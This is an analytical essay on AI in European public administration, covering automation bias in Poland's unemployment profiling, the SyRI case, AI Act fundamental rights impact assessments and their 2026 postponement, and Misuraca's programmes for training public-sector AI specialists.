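Governance with AI depends on officials who use the software without giving up their own judgement. In the 2020 report, Misuraca and van Noordt worried about officials who distrust AI and recheck all of its work. Misuraca later warned about the opposite mistake, in which officials defer to the software. The best-known figure supporting that warning comes from Poland, where clerks supposedly questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's recommendations.

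That figure is second-hand and needs some care. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, an article about public opinion, takes it from an earlier publication. The article mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from the end of 2022 at the earliest, yet it describes the Polish system in the present tense, years after the government had scrapped it. It also calls the system AI. The figure may still be right, but its original source matters because "questioned" could mean, for example, that a clerk formally changed a profile, asked a manager about it, or merely told the applicant that it looked odd.

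Even an accurate figure would not prove that clerks trusted the software. GISWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centre staff called the profiling useless in their everyday work. Many of them probably left the profiles unchanged because changing one took effort or invited questions from a manager. Staff also sometimes adjusted a profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. They entered the interview answers themselves, so they could have done this before the software produced a result, and a count of overruled recommendations would not include it.

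A low rate of changes is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. Suppose a job centre handles 10,000 cases and its clerks change 80 of the software's recommendations. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it makes 500 mistakes, and at least 420 of them go uncorrected. If it is wrong in 0.5 per cent, it makes 50 mistakes, and the clerks may have corrected them all.

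The evidence for too little trust is broader but less precise. *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* reviews studies of employment services in which caseworkers felt uneasy about algorithms, disliked becoming more like administrators or police, and resisted particular systems. These findings support Misuraca and van Noordt's concern about resistance, but they do not show that caseworkers recheck everything. Some of the resistance may also have been sensible, since a Polish clerk who ignored a bad profile was helping the applicant.

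If officials defer too much to the software, requiring a human to approve every decision provides little protection, because the human will approve nearly all of them. Officials need time to examine a case, access to the reasons behind the recommendation, and permission to disagree with it without having to give more justification than they would for agreeing. If officials trust the software too little, the agency should find out whether they are right before ordering them to rely on it, because that order would remove a safeguard.

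An agency can save time and still monitor errors by checking a sample of cases. Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to assess a case from scratch and 5 minutes to read a recommendation. Rechecking everything takes 35 minutes per case, which is longer than working without the software. If the clerk fully reassesses a random one in ten cases, the average falls to 8 minutes. Over 10,000 cases, with a true error rate of 5 per cent, the 1,000 full assessments would reveal about 50 mistakes and let the agency estimate the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Ideally, the clerk would reach a view before seeing the recommendation, since it is easy to agree with an answer already on the screen.

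Sampling would still leave about 450 mistakes in the other 9,000 cases. That may be tolerable for a list of suggested training courses, but not for refusals of benefits or accusations of fraud, where an official should examine every case even if this removes much of the saving. Misuraca's principle that humans remain in control is therefore expensive to follow in the cases where it matters most. This is the double bind again, because governments bought the software to save money.

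Citizens' trust is one of the four components of public value in the 2020 framework. Kuziemski and Misuraca suggest that data-intensive technology could either strengthen or undermine trust in government and democracy, especially during the pandemic, when governments introduced contact-tracing apps. SyRI and the Polish profiles plainly angered people, but complaints and lawsuits come from those who object most and do not measure how trust changed among everyone else.

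### Whether existing law is enough

Misuraca and van Noordt conclude in the 2020 report that governments should treat AI governance as an extension of their existing regulatory tools. They note that people often consider existing guidelines adequate to limit unwanted consequences, but that more evidence from practice might change this view. They also want policymakers to abandon the idea that AI is exceptional and learn from older ways of judging people by numbers, such as credit scores.

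The court cases largely support them. Article 8 dates from 1950 and does not mention algorithms, but it was enough to stop SyRI, as Poland's constitution was to end the profiling. This fits a principle that Misuraca and van Noordt take from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, that the slower an institution is to make rules, the less those rules should depend on a particular technology.

Enforcement was the weak point. SyRI ran for almost six years and the Polish system for about five. The Dutch regulator's objections did not prevent SyRI from starting, and in both countries it took campaigners with legal expertise to stop the software. An unemployed person with a bad profile could hardly have done it alone, and someone who needs help with this month's rent has limited use for a right that takes several years in court to enforce.

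Misuraca and van Noordt do not think voluntary ethics codes can fill this gap. They dismiss the codes' "platitudes" and call for more detailed instruments, suited to each context and backed by democratic processes. Governments were moving more slowly. Eight of the 13 national AI strategies the two researchers reviewed planned an ethical framework for the public sector, and only Estonia's raised the possibility of a general AI law.

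One of the instruments Misuraca and van Noordt discuss is an algorithmic impact assessment, which an agency would carry out as part of buying a system. It would examine the system's likely consequences and let the public question them. EU data protection law already requires a similar assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. However, they cite research by Kaminski and Malgieri which found that these data protection assessments leave little room for accountability or public involvement.

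The best argument for new rules is that they can apply before a system becomes hard to change. Misuraca and van Noordt refer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to change. Courts mostly act late, after an agency has reorganised its work around the software. If agencies had to publish an assessment before buying a system, part of the argument would happen earlier, and agencies would have to justify the system instead of leaving citizens to prove that it is harmful. The EU later adopted binding requirements in the AI Act.

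But new legislation does not always protect people. The Dutch parliament had passed a law that allowed SyRI's data sharing, and Polish legislation had introduced the profiles. In both countries, an older, more general law stopped the system. New rules help only if they restrict the government that writes them, and the double bind gives that government a reason to keep them weak.

Canada's experience illustrates the danger. Its directive on automated decision-making covers the whole federal government, but KM4S describes it as soft law with weak enforcement. Projects that count as low-impact can avoid detailed disclosure, and for other projects the public may get little more than a plain-language notice. An immigration system that only sorts files by complexity could easily seem low-impact, although an applicant whose file is sorted wrongly might consider the impact significant.

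## Human-centric AI in law, training and practice, 2021–2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law to regulate AI systems according to the risk they pose. Misuraca argued in *AI Governance*, a 2021 essay for the think tank Re-Imagine Europa, that the law would not earn people's trust by itself. He thought it had to be combined with the revised Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission presented on the same day as the proposal and which covered public investment, procurement and skills.

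### The AI Act and the money to go with it

Misuraca complained that earlier national strategies often amounted to "sermons" about raising awareness, with few "sticks", such as enforceable rules, or "carrots", such as funding. The AI Act would supply the rules. For funding, he looked to the EU's pandemic recovery fund, since member states had committed at least 20 per cent of their recovery plans to digital projects, and to a new EU digital programme with a budget of over 7.5 billion euros. He also wanted governments to change how they buy AI and welcomed the Commission's plans to help them do it.

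Money helps an agency use AI well, but it also pays for systems like SyRI, and the essay gives no evidence that public spending makes citizens more trusting. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that rules for AI will achieve little in an agency where nobody understands the technology well enough to question a supplier.

In the 2020 survey, most governments planned only to revise existing laws where necessary, but the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Italy added its own Law 132 in September 2025. Under the Italian law, public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for each one. Administrations must also let people know how a system works and keep its use traceable.

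In Misuraca's terms, Law 132 allows governance with AI and rules out governance by AI, at least on paper. This may not ensure human control in practice, since a Polish clerk who approved every profile was also formally in charge. The law also requires administrations to train their staff, but they must meet these duties with their existing staff and budgets.

### What "human-centric" would require of an agency

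After leaving the JRC, Misuraca led InTouchAI.eu, a project to promote the EU's approach to trustworthy AI around the world. ICEGOV describes it as an assignment for the Commission's foreign policy service. The project helped the EU prepare a definition of human-centric AI for a joint EU-US glossary published in 2023.

Misuraca quoted the definition in his talk that year. It calls for AI systems to be tools that serve people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human and environmental well-being. The systems should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and people should have "meaningful agency" when they interact with the technology.

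A benefits office might want to apply this to software that decides which claims to check first. Its officials would need the time and authority to change the order. Claimants would need a way to find out why their claim was delayed and to complain. To show an increase in well-being, the office would have to know whether claimants were better off, not just whether handling costs had fallen. It would also need an estimate of the system's energy use.

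The definition doesn't specify how much of any of this is enough, who should judge, or which humans should have agency. The official and the claimant may want opposite things from the same software, and a system that gives the official full control can leave the claimant with none. Diplomats can agree on such wording because it is broad, but for the same reason an agency could call almost any system human-centric, and the claim would be hard to dispute.

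### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how most kinds of high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. Stand-alone high-risk systems include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the agency must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The agency sends the results to the authority that supervises the AI market and updates the assessment if the facts change.

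This overlaps with the "negative requirements" of the 2020 framework, but it has a different purpose from a public value assessment.

| | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public value assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Whom could this system harm, and how? | Does the service improve what the public values? |
| Timing | Before first use, then updates | Before and after introduction |
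| Evidence of benefits | Not required | Essential |
| Status | A legal duty for most high-risk systems | Voluntary |

A useless system could therefore satisfy Article 27, as long as the agency had described its risks and planned for them. The benefits office could also find that its software had raised efficiency and satisfaction while treating one group of claimants unlawfully, so it needs both assessments. The rights assessment would probably not cover a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, because such a system is unlikely to count as high-risk.

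In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lets agencies refer to or copy parts of their existing data protection assessments instead of repeating the work. But those assessments leave little room for public involvement, and Article 27 of the AI Act does not itself require an agency to consult the people affected.

Earlier impact assessments also give some reason for concern. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of how public bodies try to use AI responsibly, three of which deal with impact assessments. The assessments improved transparency and privacy while a system was being designed, but these gains eroded once agencies put the system into practice, because the agencies prioritized documentation over action. None of these assessments took place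 under Article 27.

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require any public body to carry out a rights assessment. The requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will apply the rules.

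A system already in use on that date becomes subject to the rules if its design changes significantly. Otherwise, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An agency that introduced benefits software in December 2026 could run it for more than three and a half years before the duty applied. By comparison, SyRI lasted less than six years. Data protection law still applies in the meantime, and agencies can do the assessment early.

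### Training "functional specialists"

Misuraca himself has pursued the skills part of the 2021 argument more than any other. He wants governments to train "functional specialists", officials who know enough about technology, management and law to run AI projects in public services.

Misuraca, Medaglia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing competences for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* that officials who know only law and project management do not understand how AI systems work, while pure technologists may not see what makes a system valuable in a public service. One person cannot master every field equally well, so an agency has to choose which skills it needs most.

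Their tool for making that choice is the AI4Gov Canvas. They compiled a list of competences from 15 empirical studies, five policy and consultancy documents and five expert interviews. They sorted these into nine groups by field (technology, management and design, or policy, law and ethics) and by level, from general attitudes to practical skills. In an online survey, 54 people divided points among the competences in each group according to how important each was and how hard it was to obtain. The average score in every group is 100.

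Respondents gave AI project scoping 153 for importance and 143 for difficulty. They rated data governance the most difficult technical competence in its group, at 169. Knowing how to buy AI ranked first for importance in its group, which fits Misuraca's emphasis on procurement. Awareness of fairness challenges scored only 83, although the practical skill of reducing unfairness in a system ranked first in another group. The list also includes "positive attitude towards AI", with an importance of 106. This is an odd requirement for someone who may need to advise a minister against buying a system, and Misuraca warns governments about techno-solutionism.

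To design a job profile, a user of the Canvas picks nine competences that maximise total importance while keeping total difficulty to 900 or less. The limit is meant to stop agencies from advertising for a combination of skills that no candidate has. One sample profile, the "TechnoSteward", has an importance of 891 and a difficulty of 873. Nine average competences would score 900 for importance, so this profile is slightly below average on the measure it should maximise. Replacing software programming with data collection, from the same group, would raise importance to 940 and reduce difficulty to 848, but the specialist would then lack programming skills.

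A bigger problem is that respondents compared competences only within each group. Adding up the scores assumes that the average legal skill is exactly as hard to acquire as the average technical one, which nobody asked respondents to judge. Misuraca and colleagues acknowledge that they had few respondents, and they describe the Canvas as an aid to discussion. It seems useful for that, but they also suggest using it in recruitment and performance evaluation, where a misleading total could affect someone's career.

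The Canvas grew out of AI4Gov, a master's programme that Misuraca founded and that first ran in 2021–22. The technical universities of Madrid and Milan taught it over ten months, mostly online. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Master on AI for Public Services (AI4Gov)* lists the 2024–25 fee as 12,000 euros, with grants available. The programme trained more than 120 students and won a European Digital Skills Award in 2023, according to AI4Gov-X's *Accelerating AI in Europe's public sector*.

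Its successor, AI4Gov-X, is much larger. The EU co-funds the 20-million-euro project, which runs from 2025 to 2029. Misuraca has been its scientific director since January 2025. FAU's *AI4Gov-X* reports that the project aims to train 800 master's students and reach more than 2,200 other participants. The new master's, MagiX, costs 3,000 euros and is entirely online. Re-Imagine Europa's *From AI ambition to public-sector capacity* announced up to 300 places for a first class starting on 1 November 2026.

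Even if the project reaches its target of 800 graduates, that would be about 38 for each of the 21 participating countries. The graduates could make a difference in particular agencies but could not staff every public body that uses AI.

The project also surveyed its partners and received 40 replies from 36 institutions. Misuraca, Nicolosi and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional, pedagogical and strategic landscape of AI4Gov-X*, report that most courses were academic, few were aimed at working civil servants, and Western Europe was better served than Eastern Europe. These findings are plausible, but they come from institutions with an interest in providing the missing courses.

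A companion workshop paper, *Building AI and Digital Governance Transformation Capacity in the EU and beyond*, divides the functional specialist into five profiles: technical, legal and policy, service design, programme management, and foresight. Misuraca, Feijóo and colleagues planned to ask workshop participants whether the profiles were clear and distinct. Both papers came out on 12 December 2025 and appear to be Misuraca's latest publications. Neither covers the delay to the AI Act, which came later.

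### Whether training changes how agencies use AI

No published study appears to have examined whether AI4Gov graduates changed anything at their agencies. The number of students and the award are weak evidence of such changes, and the 2025 survey measured opinions about skills.

Research on other training is mixed. Ten studies in Gagua and colleagues' review covered training and similar programmes. Some programmes helped staff interpret an AI system's output, which made its use more transparent. In three studies, however, training sometimes led staff to rely more on AI and weakened their oversight of it. Ethics training often failed to produce concrete checks. A course that teaches officials how capable AI is could make them worse at noticing its mistakes, and a positive attitude towards AI would not prevent that.

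If MagiX attracts more suitable applicants than it has places, AI4Gov-X could test its own effect by choosing among them by lottery and later comparing the agencies of those who got in with the agencies of those who did not. Useful measures would include how many faulty recommendations staff caught and how many poor projects the agency cancelled. Asking graduates whether they found the course valuable would be much cheaper, but it would not measure the course's effect on their agencies.

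The law now puts less pressure on agencies to train staff. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support its development. The EU argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular, an argument that is weaker for ministries than for small firms.

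### "Déjà vu?"

In his 2023 talk, Misuraca listed familiar problems under the heading "Déjà vu?". AI use varied widely across the EU, and its public value was unclear. Governments kept running pilots without making AI part of their normal services, and there was little evidence of what worked. Some of the repetition came from reusing the same evidence, since his main data on government AI in the talk were the 230 cases from the 2020 inventory.

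There had been some progress by then. The JRC's later work on a roadmap, which he summarised in the same talk, recommended assessing AI's impact by its contribution to public values, but the recommendation did not itself provide a measurement.

More recent figures confirm the growth in activity. Galli and Valfrè (2025), in *L’Intelligenza Artificiale al servizio della Pubblica Amministrazione*, report that the Commission's database held over 2,000 public sector projects that were active or being implemented, about 80 per cent of them based on AI. This makes it harder to describe the whole public sector in terms of "endless pilots", but the total does not show how many pilots became permanent because it combines the two stages.

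Later evidence gives more support to the complaint about uneven use. In Italy, Fantoni and Rallo (2026) find "pioneer" administrations alongside others that are still exploring AI. Some unevenness is sensible, since an office with poor data may be right to wait. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* suggests that governments could adopt AI in stages that suit their capacities.

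The diagnosis remains strongest on public value. Six years after Misuraca and van Noordt proposed their framework, agencies still needed advice to measure what their systems achieved. SDA Bocconi (2026), a Milan business school that coordinates an EU-backed AI hub for Italian public bodies, lists measurement among its main recommendations to them, along with governance and skills.

Generative AI, which produces text and other content, makes the impact and risks of AI in public services harder to assess. In 2023 Misuraca urged governments to anticipate its risks and exploit its "enormous opportunities". His earlier inventory, however, had counted systems built for a recognisable task, whereas an official may use the same general assistant to summarise a report and to draft a benefit refusal. An inventory would record a single tool, although drafting the refusal needs far more scrutiny.

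AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, also make it harder to distinguish governance with AI from governance by AI. If an agent collects a claimant's documents, checks them against the rules and writes the decision, the official sees only the result and would have to go back to the documents to review it properly.
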